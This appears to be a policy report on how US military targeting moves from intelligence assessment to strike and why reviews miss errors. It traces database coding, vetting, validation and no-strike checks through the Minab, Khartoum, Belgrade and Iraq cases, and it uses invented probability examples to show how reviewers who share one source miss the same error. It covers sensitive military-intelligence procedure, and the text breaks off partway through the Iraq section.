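# From intelligence assessment to military strike: how targeting decisions escape independent challenge

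## How an intelligence assessment becomes a target

Targeting is how armed forces choose what to attack, learn enough about it to attack it, and decide who may give the order. It depends on intelligence assessments, which are analysts' judgements about what a place is or who a person is, based on satellite images, intercepted messages, informants and public records. Some of those judgements turn out wrong. In 1998 the United States destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum that it believed was making an ingredient of nerve gas. In 1999 it bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by mistake, and in 2021 it killed an aid worker and members of his family in Kabul. On 28 February 2026 a Tomahawk cruise missile hit a girls' elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. *When Intelligence Fails* (2026), Just Security's legal analysis of the strike, reports at least 165 deaths. Several people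 had looked at each of these targets beforehand, but none of them stopped the attack. This report examines why, and what changes now that software gathers and proposes targets.

This section starts with the American procedure because the strikes were American and much of the procedure is public. *Target Development Standards* (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2016) sets out the rules for writing up and checking a possible target. *Joint Publication 3-60* (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2018) covers the whole cycle, from the commander's aims to the damage report. When the 2016 document became public, Aftergood highlighted its bold-type warning that careless target development can do strategic harm to the United States and its allies (*Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy*, 2016). Staffs may now use later editions. A March 2025 chart marks the Joint Chiefs' current publications as open only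 to holders of a military access card (Joint Chiefs of Staff, 2025).

### A building enters the database

In a hypothetical case, an analyst reviews images of a two-storey building at the edge of a hostile naval base and judges that it is probably a barracks. She has moderate confidence because the building shares a wall with the base, but the last clear image is two years old. This intelligence assessment contains a claim, a degree of confidence, a reason and a date.

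The claim goes into the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB), which holds the Defense Department's worldwide records on foreign forces and installations. The building's record gives its identifying number, country, location, name and category code, a standard code for its use. Targeting staff build an electronic target folder around the record, with a description, annotated images, an account of why the building matters to the enemy, and the sources. Under Joint Chiefs of Staff rules, only the "responsible producer", the organisation assigned that subject, can create, change or delete a record in the controlled part of the database. Other analysts with write access submit a proposed change and wait for the producer to review it. This keeps careless entries out, but it also means that an analyst elsewhere who notices a new wall between the block and the base can't correct the record herself.

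The analyst's uncertainty is first left out when a site is given a category code. The code is one value from a list, and it looks the same whether the analyst was almost certain or only leaning towards that answer. "Probably a barracks, on a two-year-old image" becomes "barracks". The doubt may well remain in the folder, among the remarks and source references, but a targeting officer who wants every barracks on a stretch of coast searches by code and may not read that far.

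If the building moves up the list, a certified analyst later measures an aimpoint, the exact three-dimensional position where the weapon should land. This is the most precise figure in the folder, but it has no bearing on whether soldiers sleep there. Someone who opens the finished folder sees a name, a code and an exact coordinate, and can easily forget that soldiers only "probably" sleep in the building.

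### Development and vetting

Any combatant command (a headquarters in charge of US forces in one region or for one function), service or agency can nominate the building for target development. This is the work of identifying, describing and documenting a possible target before anyone decides to attack it. Staff bring the target folder up to a set standard, and reviewers inside the command go over it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff describe this review as independent, and the reviewers can return a nomination with written reasons. But they check only whether the folder is complete and properly documented, so a well-documented mistake passes.

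The next step is vetting, in which intelligence staff check that the information behind a proposed target is accurate. It is the only step with this as its main purpose. The Joint Chiefs of Staff added a discussion of vetting to their targeting doctrine when they replaced the 2002 edition. The command normally sends the folder to four agencies: the CIA; the Pentagon's own Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA); the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which analyses imagery; and the National Security Agency, which intercepts communications. They consider nine elements. Some are matters of record, such as the building's name, location, function code and description. Others call for judgement: what the place does for the enemy, how much it matters to the larger system, how its parts are laid out, what an attack would achieve, and how good the sourcing is.

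Each agency then casts one of four votes: concur, concur with comments, nonconcur or abstain. "Concur with comments" covers minor errors and additional information. An agency abstains if it has no expertise on that type of target or no intelligence to check it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff write that vetting serves to establish a confidence level in the description of the target, but none of the four votes is a level of confidence. An agency that thinks a building is 70 per cent likely to be a barracks has to choose one of the four and record its doubt in a comment.

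Some of the smaller rules are good. If an agency does not vote, staff must tell the officer who validates the target that it did not respond, and may not record an abstention. Each agency votes within its own discipline, based on intelligence it produces itself, which is the closest the process comes to a second source. How close it comes depends on the agency, because if the DIA votes on a record it wrote, it is only repeating its original judgement.

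### When vetting is required

Press accounts of the Minab strike have called vetting optional, and two public documents from the Joint Chiefs of Staff confirm this. In 2016 the Joint Chiefs made vetting the third of eight steps and wrote that its importance "cannot be overstated", but allowed commanders to forgo it at their own operational risk. In 2018 they called it "an optional process". The joint force commander, the officer who runs an operation across all the services, starts it for targets that seem at high risk of mischaracterisation or that may have both military and civilian uses. The Joint Chiefs reasoned that vetting every target would strain the agencies and draw analysts away from the hard cases. Figures in the 2016 document support this. A routine request takes 10 working days and an expedited one up to 48 hours. One session should hold about 20 targets, so a list of 1,000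 would need around 50 sessions.

The weak point is the trigger. A commander has to suspect that a record is wrong before ordering the check that would show it to be wrong, and a stale record looks like any other. (MIDB, as the Minab strike would show, held some very old ones.)

Practice may be stricter than the text. The same 2018 Joint Chiefs of Staff publication describes deliberate targeting as a process that yields "properly vetted and validated" targets, which an officer could fairly read as an expectation that targets will be vetted. A former senior intelligence official went further, telling the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip vetting on the first day of a new campaign. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises the Los Angeles Times report, adds that it remains unclear whether anyone ordered vetting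 before Minab.

A target can stay on a list for years, and each command sets its own limit on how old the supporting intelligence may be. Once the intelligence passes that limit, the rules call for staff to notify the validating officer and remove the target from the list, and the target should be vetted and validated again before it returns. Within the limit, the Joint Chiefs of Staff call for a second vetting only if someone has observed a significant change in the site's function. Much therefore depends on the limit a command chooses and on whether staff re-examine the site when they update the file or only change the date.

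### Validation, the no-strike list and the estimate of harm

Validation is a compulsory check that attacking the target would serve the commander's aims, and that the law and the rules of engagement (the orders on when the military may use force) allow it. The joint force commander has the authority to validate targets and can delegate it to a general or admiral, typically the head of operations. A legal adviser makes a recommendation.

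The Joint Chiefs of Staff deliberately keep the two checks separate. Agencies that vote on accuracy must set aside concerns about the attack itself, which the validating officer considers afterwards. The lawyer therefore asks, roughly, whether the military may attack the site if it is a barracks, and the answer is usually yes. Just Security similarly concludes that, in Minab, a legal review that started from the DIA's outdated classification would not have found the error.

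Another safeguard is the no-strike list, which names protected places, such as schools, hospitals and embassies, that forces may not attack unless they lose that protection, for instance because troops have moved in. The Joint Chiefs of Staff require staff to request a place's removal from the list before anyone can lawfully authorise a strike there. But MIDB holds the no-strike lists as well as the target lists, and category codes help to sort both. Even an inactive record can go on the no-strike list if its code is a protected one. If our block has become a school but the code that made it a target still reads "barracks", a check of the no-strike list won't find it unless someone has entered the school separately.

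Next, staff choose a weapon, and trained specialists estimate the risk it poses to people and buildings other than the target, a process known as collateral damage estimation. If the expected harm exceeds a limit for the theatre, the decision moves up to the Secretary of Defense or the President. The estimate also depends on the target's category code, because specialists would not count pupils in a building coded as a barracks. Just Security points out that an officer who sincerely believed the Minab school was an unoccupied military building might have found minimal risk to civilians. A wrong code can therefore lower the estimate and keep the decision from going to the senior officials who would have received it had the estimate been higher.

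### Approval, strike and damage assessment

Staff condense each folder into a brief, and planners merge the nominations and rank them. The commander sees the building as one line in a list, and approves, rejects or amends that list. The Joint Chiefs of Staff want the intelligence agencies to have another chance to raise concerns at this stage, especially if considerable time has passed since validation. A ship or squadron then receives its orders, with the target and its aimpoints.

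Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports from interviews with former military officials that reviewers go over such targets once more 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something seems odd, they can ask for software that compares old and new satellite images for changes. Whether they ask matters a good deal, because reviewers who see one picture of a walled compound and a file that describes one have little reason to doubt the file.

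After the attack, staff assess the battle damage in stages. They first confirm that the weapon hit and estimate the physical damage, and later judge whether the target, and the larger system it belonged to, still works. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the organisations that developed a target should also assess it. This makes sense because they know the site best, but they also start from their own record, on which a collapsed "barracks" is a success. Staff assess harm to civilians in the same phase, but in this case they would look for it around the building, not inside it.

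### Targets found at short notice

The process described so far applies to deliberate targets, which staff select and prepare in advance. Forces find and attack dynamic targets at short notice, usually within the current 24-hour period. The steps are find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The Joint Chiefs of Staff apply the same general standards of care to dynamic targets but accept less detail, and they treat a target as fully developed once the intelligence meets operational and legal requirements. Even 48-hour vetting is too slow for most dynamic targets. ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Dynamic Targeting* (2022) contains fuller instructions, but its distribution is restricted.

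Dynamic and deliberate attacks tend to go wrong in different ways. With a dynamic target, someone is normally watching and must positively identify it from sensor data before anyone fires, so an old database entry matters less. The danger is that perhaps only a few people, working in a hurry, may misinterpret what they see. A single aircraft can find, identify, strike and assess a target after a much shorter approval process. A deliberate target may have had months of preparation and a dozen reviewers, but quite possibly none of them has looked at the building recently.

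### The duty to verify

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian, and to cancel or halt the attack once it is clear that the target is not military. The United States is not a party to the protocol, but the duty still binds it as customary law (rules that states follow in practice and accept as binding without a treaty), as Just Security and Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) both state. The Joint Chiefs of Staff include the duty to cancel in their own doctrine.

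Most of the argument is over the word "feasible". What is feasible depends on time, resources and circumstances, so staff following a truck that is about to drive off can do less than staff with a fixed building and months to plan. The duty is therefore most demanding for deliberate targets. Just Security argues that using years-old data is hard to reconcile with "everything feasible" when the site cannot move, US forces have access to the area, and commercial satellite images show the change.

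On the American view, an attack meets the obligation if the attacker believed, in good faith and reasonably, that the target was lawful, given the information available at the time. Commanders may therefore rely on staff work instead of examining every target themselves, as long as it is reasonable to do so. That reliance is easier to call reasonable if the commander asked how old the intelligence was and which agencies had voted. Recent practice also gives a rough measure of what is reasonable, because it is difficult to maintain that a precaution is infeasible after taking it routinely. Human Rights Watch lists precautions that US forces had adopted in the years before Minab, including the use of several intelligence sources and of teams who advise on the civilian surroundings.

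Just Security spreads the responsibility for verification across the DIA, the targeting officers of Central Command (the combatant command for the Middle East), the lawyers and the commander. This is probably right as a matter of law, but in practice each of them can say they reasonably relied on one of the others. An attack that nobody verified can therefore go ahead even if no one acted unreasonably.

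### Three tests of independence

The number of reviewers is a poor guide to how well a target has been checked, because reviewers who rely on the same faulty record can all miss the same error. Suppose that 1 record in 20 is wrong, and that each of three reviewers catches a wrong record 7 times in 10. If they use different evidence and miss errors independently, the chance that a given target is wrong and nobody notices is 0.05 × 0.3³, or about 1 in 740. If all three rely on the same record and the mistake is in it, none of them catches it, and the chance stays at 1 in 20. On a list of 1,000 targets, that means about 50 undetected errors instead of one or two. These figures are made up, and real reviewers fall somewhere between the two extremes.

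A review by someone else is therefore an independent challenge only if the reviewers use evidence other than the record and the folder (separate evidence), do not answer to the people who want the target attacked (separate interests), and can delay or stop the attack (power to stop). We apply these three tests below to the checks on our building, based on a reading of the public rules.

| Check | Separate evidence | Separate interests | Power to stop |
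|---|---|---|---|
| Review of the folder | No | Partly: other staff, same command | Yes, can send it back |
| Vetting | Yes, if the agency has its own reporting | Mostly, unless the agency wrote the record | No |
| Validation | No | No | Yes |
| Legal advice | No | Partly: own professional duties, same command | No, recommends only |
| Estimate of civilian harm | Little | No | No, but can send the decision higher |
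| Last look before the strike | Only with new images | No | Can flag the target for further review |

No check passes all three. Vetting comes closest but fails on power. The Joint Chiefs of Staff state that the agencies' answers do not restrict a commander's authority to attack. The answers are meant to make the risk and uncertainty clear to the commander, who carries that risk alone. If an outside agency had a veto, it would be harder to say who was responsible for a bad strike, or for an enemy battery that survived because an analyst was unsure. This is a serious objection to a veto, but a weaker one to a power of delay. If an agency could only delay a strike until someone took a new picture, the commander would still make the decision and be responsible for it.

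## Khartoum 1998 and Belgrade 1999: several reviews, one source of information

On 13 February 1991, during the Gulf War, American aircraft dropped two laser-guided bombs on a concrete bunker in Amiriyah, a district of western Baghdad. Iraq had built it as an air-raid shelter and later reinforced it. US analysts believed it had become a military command post, because they had seen army vehicles, guards, a fence and fresh camouflage on the roof, and picked up signs of military communications. They did not know that families from the neighbourhood slept there at night. The bombs killed several hundred civilians.

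The analysts may have been right about the command post, but they had looked only for signs of soldiers, which could not show who else came in after dark. Afterwards General Norman Schwarzkopf, who commanded the campaign, reviewed targets in Baghdad himself, and attacks on the city fell sharply. This probably saved lives, since attacking fewer buildings means fewer mistakes. But it gave nobody a better way to find out who was inside a building, because a general looking at the same photograph of a roof as a captain has no more information about the people under it.

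### A soil sample in Khartoum

On 7 August 1998 al-Qaeda, Osama bin Laden's organisation, bombed the US embassies in Kenya and Tanzania and killed more than 200 people. Thirteen days later the United States fired cruise missiles at camps in Afghanistan and at the al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum, the capital of Sudan. The attack on the factory killed one person and injured others.

Arms experts had long suspected Sudan of working on chemical weapons with Iraq and other countries, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sudan Link to Illegal Arms Long Suspected* (1998), but evidence came only when US agents collected soil from around the factory. American officials said the soil contained EMPTA, a chemical used to make the nerve agent VX, but released very little else. *Analytical credibility* (Rouhi, 1999) reported that an agent had supposedly taken the sample two months before the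 attack and that the analysis followed a month later. Human Rights Watch (1998) objected that this showed only that EMPTA had been there months earlier, whereas a lawful target must be serving a military purpose at the time of the attack.

Officials also said at first that EMPTA had no use except in making VX. But a spokesperson for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, the international body that polices the ban, said it had legitimate commercial uses, according to Democracy Now!'s *Empta*.

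Linking the soil to bin Laden took several more steps. Clarke and McCarthy (2000) set them out in *Response to the President Concerning the Al-Shifa Target*, a secret memorandum since declassified in part. Both were on the staff of the National Security Council, the President's foreign policy and security office. They wrote that bin Laden had given money to Sudan's Military Industries Corporation, which ran the country's chemical weapons programme, and that US intelligence agencies judged al-Shifa to be part of the corporation. So "by inference" the factory was associated with bin Laden.

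The link between the factory and the corporation is the weak step. Further into the memorandum, Clarke and McCarthy explain that the agencies had inferred this link from the soil sample, the corporation's chemical weapons work and bin Laden's links to the corporation. Yet on the first page they present the chemical and the agencies' judgement as two separate reasons for the strike, which counts the soil sample twice. If someone had contaminated the sample, mixed it up or misread the test, both reasons would have failed, and a President reading the first page could not have known that both depended on the same sample.

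Some of the evidence linking bin Laden to al-Shifa did not depend on the soil sample. A money manager for bin Laden, who defected to Saudi Arabia in early 1998, claimed that bin Laden had invested in the factory, and another source alleged that he owned it. The factory's general manager lived in a house in Khartoum where bin Laden had once lived. This evidence concerned who was behind the factory, not what it made. The information about ownership was also out of date. Clarke and McCarthy admit that when the government attacked, it did not know that a businessman named Salah Idris had acquired the plant. Sources later described Idris as a front man for bin Laden, while a few others denied any link. The US Treasury froze Idris's bank accounts after the strike and released them in 1999 after he sued.

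### A small circle and its doubters

Very few people were in a position to object. The White House expected bin Laden to be at one of the Afghan camps on 20 August and feared that a leak would warn him, so it limited planning to the President, his national security adviser Samuel Berger, the heads of the CIA, State and Defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and a handful of aides. That October, Seymour Hersh reported in the New Yorker that this group had excluded the heads of the armed services and the director of the FBI until very late.

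Doubts still reached the people choosing the targets. According to the report of the 9/11 Commission (2004), the official inquiry into the later attacks on New York and Washington, McCarthy warned Berger on 11 August that the government needed much better intelligence on al-Shifa before it seriously considered any option. Clinton did remove another Khartoum site from the list, a tannery that bin Laden was thought to own, because destroying it would kill people without doing him much harm. An objection about the value of an attack could therefore succeed even at the last minute, but McCarthy's objection about the accuracy of the intelligence did not.

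Analysts at the State Department's Bureau of Intelligence and Research, a small office that analyses other agencies' reporting, also had doubts. James Risen of the New York Times, quoted in the Wikipedia article *Al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory*, wrote that after the strike they "renewed their doubts" and took them to Phyllis Oakley, the assistant secretary in charge of the bureau. Oakley asked whether the CIA might have evidence that they had not seen. They found that it had none and began drafting a report that said so. Officials told Risen that superiors in the department then encouraged the analysts to drop it.

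By the tests in the previous section, these analysts had separate interests, since they did not work for the people who wanted the strike. But they had no soil sample of their own and no authority to delay the strike. They objected that the evidence could not support the conclusion, which a careful reader can establish without new evidence. That sort of challenge takes little time or effort, but it only works if someone invites it before the missiles are launched.

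### The case for the strike

In April 2000 Clinton read that the CIA had punished staff for bombing the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and asked whether the agency had picked the wrong target in Sudan as well. Clarke and McCarthy drafted their memorandum as Berger's reply to him. Clarke, the White House's counterterrorism chief, had helped to plan the Sudan strike, so the reply came from people with a stake in the answer.

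It is still a serious defence. Bin Laden had shown that he meant to kill Americans. He also had a clear interest in chemical weapons, and information gathered since the strike strengthened the evidence for that interest. The defence also relies on the claim that EMPTA had "no alternative use at the site", which is narrower than the original claim that it had no other use anywhere. Iraq was the only other country known to have pursued the EMPTA route to VX, and managers at al-Shifa had dealt directly with officials of the Iraqi VX programme, although their one documented contract was for veterinary medicines, which the factory never delivered. Clarke and McCarthy conceded that the case rested on "incomplete, but persuasive, information".

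Berger gave the 9/11 Commission a different reason. He had asked himself what would happen if the government spared the factory and someone released nerve gas in the New York subway two weeks later. This is a reasonable argument, within limits, about how sure a President needs to be. If the possible attack is terrible enough, a 40 per cent chance that the factory is making nerve gas might justify destroying it at night, when it is nearly empty. But the President needs to know that the chance is 40 per cent before acting on it, so the argument does not excuse presenting an inference from the soil as a second finding.

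Outsiders could not settle the matter afterwards because, according to the World Socialist Web Site (1999), officials refused to let independent analysts verify their evidence or to examine what the owner had gathered. Kroll Associates, an investigations firm working for Idris, found no sign of secret activity and no more security than at any chemical plant. Kroll had an incentive to favour its client, and finding the site clean months later does not prove that it was clean before. Still, the 9/11 Commission found that no independent evidence had emerged to support the CIA's assessment, although Clinton, Berger, Tenet and Clarke all stood by the decision when it questioned them.

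### How the CIA located a building in Belgrade

The Belgrade case is easier to judge because everyone agrees that the building was the Chinese embassy. In the spring of 1999 NATO bombed Yugoslavia for 78 days to stop Yugoslav forces from attacking ethnic Albanians in Kosovo. Around midnight on 7 May an American B-2 bomber dropped five satellite-guided bombs on the embassy, killing three Chinese journalists and injuring at least 20 people. The crew had orders to destroy the headquarters of the Federal Directorate for Supply and Procurement, a Yugoslav agency that bought and sold military equipment.

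The fullest official account is the CIA's *DCI Statement on the Belgrade Chinese Embassy Bombing* (1999), the testimony that George Tenet, the Director of Central Intelligence (DCI), gave to a House committee that July. The CIA did not normally prepare complete target proposals, and according to the Los Angeles Times' *CIA's One Choice of Target in War Led to Embassy Blast* (1999), this was the only target it picked in the campaign. The agency had a street address for the directorate, Bulevar Umetnosti 2 in New Belgrade, but needed coordinates. An officer tried three maps, from 1989, 1996 and 1997. None of them marked the directorate or showed the embassy at its actual location.

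So the officer worked out the position from street numbers, a method Pickering (1999) explained to the Chinese government in *Pickering on Embassy Bombing*. The map did show the Hyatt hotel, the Intercontinental hotel and the headquarters of the Serbian Socialist Party, all about a mile to the east and all with known addresses. The officer drew parallel lines from these buildings to Bulevar Umetnosti and assumed that its numbers ran as they did on the streets where the three buildings stood. This works only if parallel streets have odd and even numbers on the same sides and in the same sequence. Those in New Belgrade did not, so the lines led to a building about 300 metres from the right one.

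Soldiers use this kind of technique to find roughly where they are or where a distant object lies. It is unsuitable for aiming a bomb at one office building among several, as Tenet said. But an approximate position looks exact once someone has typed it into a form, just as "probably a barracks" becomes "barracks". The CIA reviewed the proposal at three meetings, and nobody asked how the officer had found the building. The package went out with no caution about the location.

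The New York Times investigated the bombing in April 2000 and found that the proposal had begun even more casually, according to *New York Times Reports on Embassy Bombing Investigation* by FAIR, a group that campaigns on media coverage. The Times traced it to the CIA's Counter-Proliferation Division, a small office that had no experience of targeting or of the Balkans and was concerned with the spread of missiles and weapons of mass destruction. An analyst there downloaded a targeting form from a secure Pentagon computer, filled it in and sent it to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, where the proposal looked more advanced than it was.

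### What the reviewers compared

A target database might have exposed the mistake by showing where the directorate was, or a no-strike list by showing that an embassy stood at the coordinates. The embassy had moved to New Belgrade in 1996, but every relevant database still had it at its old address, some four miles away. American diplomats had visited the new building, and Pickering acknowledged that its address was in the phone book and the diplomatic list. A 1997 intelligence report on another subject also gave the correct address, but no one copied it into the databases.

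Tenet gave two reasons for this. Analysts built the databases to catalogue targets, and recording places to avoid was a much lower priority. Keeping any database current was also dull, thankless work that managers cut first when they were short of staff. Pickering added that the target database and the no-strike list were not compiled independently, which matters more here than either of Tenet's reasons. Both contained the old address, so staff who checked one against the other found no discrepancy.

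Reviewers at higher levels were no better placed to catch a mistake. At European Command, the US headquarters responsible for the region, staff compared the coordinates on the target sheet with those in the database, but an analyst at the National Imagery and Mapping Agency had taken the database coordinates from the same proposal. The CIA statement rightly calls this process circular, since it could only show that the coordinates had been copied correctly. Staff also looked for protected places nearby, found none in the database and concluded that the risk was low. The package then went to the Pentagon, where another review found nothing new. Through an oversight, it never went to any agency outside the Defense Department.

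Officers at the approval stage sensibly asked whether the directorate was a legitimate target, how its loss would affect the Yugoslav war effort, and how to limit the damage around it. Hamre (1999), then deputy secretary of defense, told the same committee in *Inadvertent Bombing of the Chinese Embassy in Belgrade, Yugoslavia, May 7, 1999* that these officers did not normally question how a target had been located. He believed that senior officers would have challenged the location if the folder had described the method. That seems plausible, since most people would worry about a location based on street numbers extrapolated from a hotel a mile away. The officers therefore failed to catch the error partly because the CIA had left the method out of the folder.

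Tenet and Pickering also said that satellite images of the building showed no flags, seals or other markings. But according to the BBC's *The night the US bombed a Chinese embassy*, a visitor would have found a gated compound with a green-tiled roof, a bronze plaque and a large red flag. A senior intelligence official told the New York Times that any imagery expert should have seen that it looked nothing like a warehouse or a Serbian government office. The reviewers had the images, but they were assessing what damage the bombs might do nearby, and nobody had asked them whether the target was the right building.

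### The officer who had doubts

One intelligence officer did have separate evidence. He heard of the proposal by chance and remembered seeing, some years earlier, that the directorate was a block away from the building the CIA had chosen. Targeting was not his job, but he started making calls.

On Tuesday 4 May, three days before the attack, he telephoned the officer responsible for the target at the task force in Naples and said he thought the location was wrong and was trying to sort it out. That evening he found information that tended to confirm this, but he did not manage to pass it on before leaving for a training course on 6 and 7 May. According to Tenet, he did not yet know that the directorate was on the list of bombing targets. He returned to his office on the Friday afternoon and learned that the attack was set for that night. He could not reach the first officer in Naples, and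 a second told him that the aircraft was already on its way. He tried to explain that the building might not be the headquarters, but the people in Europe later said they had understood him to mean that it was another of the directorate's buildings, and so still a legitimate target.

The accounts differ on when the officer began to have doubts. Tenet said it was "very late in the process", while Pickering said it was early on. The New York Times reported that he called a mapping official eight days before the strike, failed to get a meeting with the analyst who had proposed the target, and then received six more images that convinced him the building was the wrong one. Officers in Naples told the paper that he had not made his concerns sound serious enough. If the Times is right, the officer and the analyst, both CIA employees, had over a week in which one conversation could have settled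 the matter.

His lack of authority mattered more than the missed calls. On either timetable, he was asking for a favour. He had no standing to review the target and no form to fill in, and no rule required anyone in Naples to hold the aircraft until he got an answer. He also carried the burden of proof, because the CIA had named the wrong building without reservation and he could say only that it might be wrong. He never suspected that it was an embassy. If he had, even a vaguer warning would probably have been enough to stop the strike.

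### Punishment, disbelief and claims of intent

In April 2000 the CIA dismissed one mid-level employee and gave warnings or letters of reprimand to six others, including a senior officer and four managers (Swan, 2000, *CIA-Embassy*, Voice of America). The letters barred raises and promotions for a year. A lawyer for one of those reprimanded called them scapegoats for a faulty system. The complaint had some merit, because the government announced punishments only at the CIA. Hamre had told Congress that the bombing was ultimately the Defense Department's error, and several of the reviews that missed the error took place there.

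China never accepted the explanation. By the time Washington reported the results of its review in April 2000, China had received $4.5 million for the dead and injured, and the two governments had agreed that the United States would pay a further $28 million for the embassy. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Spokesman on the Briefing by the US on its review results* (2000) argues that the embassy bore unmistakable symbols, that US maps showed it clearly, and that it looked nothing like the directorate half a kilometre away. The ministry also found it hard to believe that several people had neglected their duties and that the review of the target had then failed at every level. It counted eight punished officers, not seven.

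Some European journalists also thought the bombing was deliberate. In October 1999 the Observer in London and Politiken in Copenhagen, citing unnamed NATO sources, reported that the United States had taken the embassy off the list of prohibited targets and then bombed it on purpose because it was relaying radio signals for the Yugoslav army. Madeleine Albright, the secretary of state, called the story "balderdash". William Arkin, a military analyst, blamed "some bonehead at the CIA" with a map, in Salon's *A "boneheaded" bombing* (2000). Steven Lee Myers, who led the New York Times investigation, interviewed more than 30 officials and found no evidence of intent. He told the Columbia Journalism Review, in *NATO bombed a Chinese embassy* (2024), that no journalist had since been able to match the Observer's claims, though he would not rule out that more might emerge. The story's two reporters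 told the BBC in 2019 that they stood by it.

An accident is the better-supported explanation. It accounts for the officer's calls and the odd choice of method, while the case for intent still depends on anonymous sources after a quarter of a century. The records can't rule out intent completely, however, because reviewers who only compared one record with another would have missed a deliberate false entry as easily as an honest mistake.

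### The arithmetic of a shared source

China's point about the reviews deserves an answer, because most people would share the intuition that four checks in a row should rarely all miss a mistake, even if one check often does. The previous section compared reviewers who share no evidence with reviewers who share all of it. Reviewers usually share some, and another example with invented numbers can show the effect of this partial overlap.

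Suppose that a list has 1,000 targets, that 10 of them are mislabelled, and that each of four reviews catches 70 per cent of the errors that reach it. If the reviews were fully independent, the number left at the end would be

10 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.081

This is less than a tenth of an error. A given mistake has about a 0.8 per cent chance of passing all four reviews, so someone who hears that it did has reason to be suspicious.

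Now suppose that five of the ten errors are invisible in the record that all four reviewers use. The folder says "directorate", the database says "directorate", and the no-strike list has nothing at that spot. No amount of care will find these five. The other five go through the reviews as before:

5 + (5 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3) = 5.04

About five errors remain, over 60 times as many as if the reviews were independent, although the reviewers are just as good and just as numerous. A commander who treats the reviews as independent will think that an approved target has about a 1 in 12,000 chance of being wrong, when the true figure is about 1 in 200. If a mistake is invisible in the record, every level of review should be expected to miss it. This rebuts one of China's arguments, but not the one about the flag.

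The obvious response to a bad strike is to add another review. A fifth review of the same record brings the total from 5.04 down to 5.01. Better reviewers hardly help either: if all four caught 90 per cent of what they could see, five errors would still remain. One check on fresh evidence does far more. If someone looks at the place itself, or asks a person who has been there, and this catches 70 per cent of the errors of both kinds, what remains is

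5.04 × 0.3 = 1.5

The fresh check removes three or four errors, while the fifth review removed almost none. It would have taken little effort in Belgrade, where US officials who had served in the city knew where the Chinese embassy was. But the check must draw on separate information. If an analyst consults a second database copied from the first, the figure stays at 5.01.

Another way to lower the total is to make hidden errors visible. Hamre suggested adding to the folder a description of how staff had located the target. He suggested higher standards for office buildings in cities than for targets such as oil refineries, which anyone can recognise from the air. If this exposed three of the five hidden errors to the four existing reviews, about two would remain instead of five, without adding reviewers.

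Real reviews are less tidy than this. In Belgrade the catch rate for a wrong location was close to zero whatever the record contained, because nobody thought it was their job to question the location. The true number of errors is also hard to know. Hamre told Congress that the Belgrade target was the only one of some 900 that staff had misidentified during target development, and that the system had worked for 99.9 per cent of them. But it was public knowledge within hours that the bombs had hit an embassy. If the street numbers had led to an empty office block instead, nobody might have reported a mistake, and the damage assessment might have recorded a success.

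The government mostly fixed its records of where buildings were. The DIA and the mapping agency set up faster procedures for urgent corrections, agencies had to report when a foreign embassy moved or opened, and officials promised to ask other governments where their buildings were. These sensible steps made another embassy bombing less likely, but they did much less to protect the clinics, offices and schools that open every year without a foreign ministry announcing them. In 2026, an outdated record led American forces to target one of those schools.

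## Iraq 2002–2005: the weapons estimate and the reform of analysis

In October 2002 US intelligence agencies misjudged Iraq's weapons in a National Intelligence Estimate, the document in which they give their joint view and print any agency's dissent. They wrote that Iraq "has chemical and biological weapons", was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme and would probably have a bomb within the decade. The United States and Britain invaded in March 2003. The Iraq Survey Group, the American-led team that then searched for the weapons, found no significant stockpiles and concluded that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme in 1991.

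Investigators have examined the Iraq weapons estimate more closely than almost any strike, although it was not a target folder. The Senate Intelligence Committee's *Report on the U.S. Intelligence Community's Prewar Intelligence Assessments on Iraq* (2004) drew on more than 200 interviews and 30,000 pages of documents. The WMD Commission, led by former senator Charles Robb and judge Laurence Silberman, reported to President Bush on intelligence about weapons of mass destruction, and its *Case Study* (2005) is the Iraq chapter of that report. In Britain, a committee under Lord Butler, a former head of the civil service, produced the *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), known as the Butler Review.

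### How a hypothesis hardened

The agencies had good reasons to suspect Iraq. It had used chemical weapons in the 1980s, and after the 1991 war inspectors found a nuclear programme far more advanced than any intelligence service had thought. Iraq then deceived those inspectors for years. The WMD Commission faulted analysts for letting the hypothesis that Iraq still had hidden weapons become a presumption, so that in practice someone would have had to prove that Iraq had none. It did not fault them for starting from that hypothesis.

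UN inspectors had been the US intelligence agencies' main source on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction until the inspectors left in December 1998. The Senate Intelligence Committee found that the agencies then had no sources inside Iraq reporting on these weapons. Instructions to intelligence collectors assumed the weapons existed and asked about their extent and location. The agencies regarded informants who denied that there were any weapons as lying or ignorant, and those who described weapons as valuable. Analysts attributed the shortage of evidence to Iraqi concealment, and even took it as a hint that the programmes were larger than they could show. Because reports of weapons and reports of no weapons could both be taken as support for the assumption that Iraq had them, neither did much to test it.

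The agencies also had to work quickly, because senators wanted the estimate before they debated authorising war. Staff had 19 days, from 12 September to 1 October, for work that typically took three to six months. They began by copying language from existing papers, held one all-day meeting and sent nothing to outside experts. The vice chairman of the council in charge of the estimate said that outsiders would only have been "an amen chorus". He may have been right, in which case more time would not have helped much.

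Analysts built new assessments mainly on earlier ones and left the earlier doubts behind, a practice the committee called "layering". In its example, analysts treated the presence of a certain tanker truck as a possible sign of chemical or biological weapons activity. They relied on this to judge that Iraq might have been moving chemical weapons in the spring of 2002. They then relied on that judgement to conclude that Iraq had restarted production and held as much as 500 metric tons of agent, much of it less than a year old.

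Suppose, with invented figures, that each of these three steps was 70 per cent likely to be right, given the one before:

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.34

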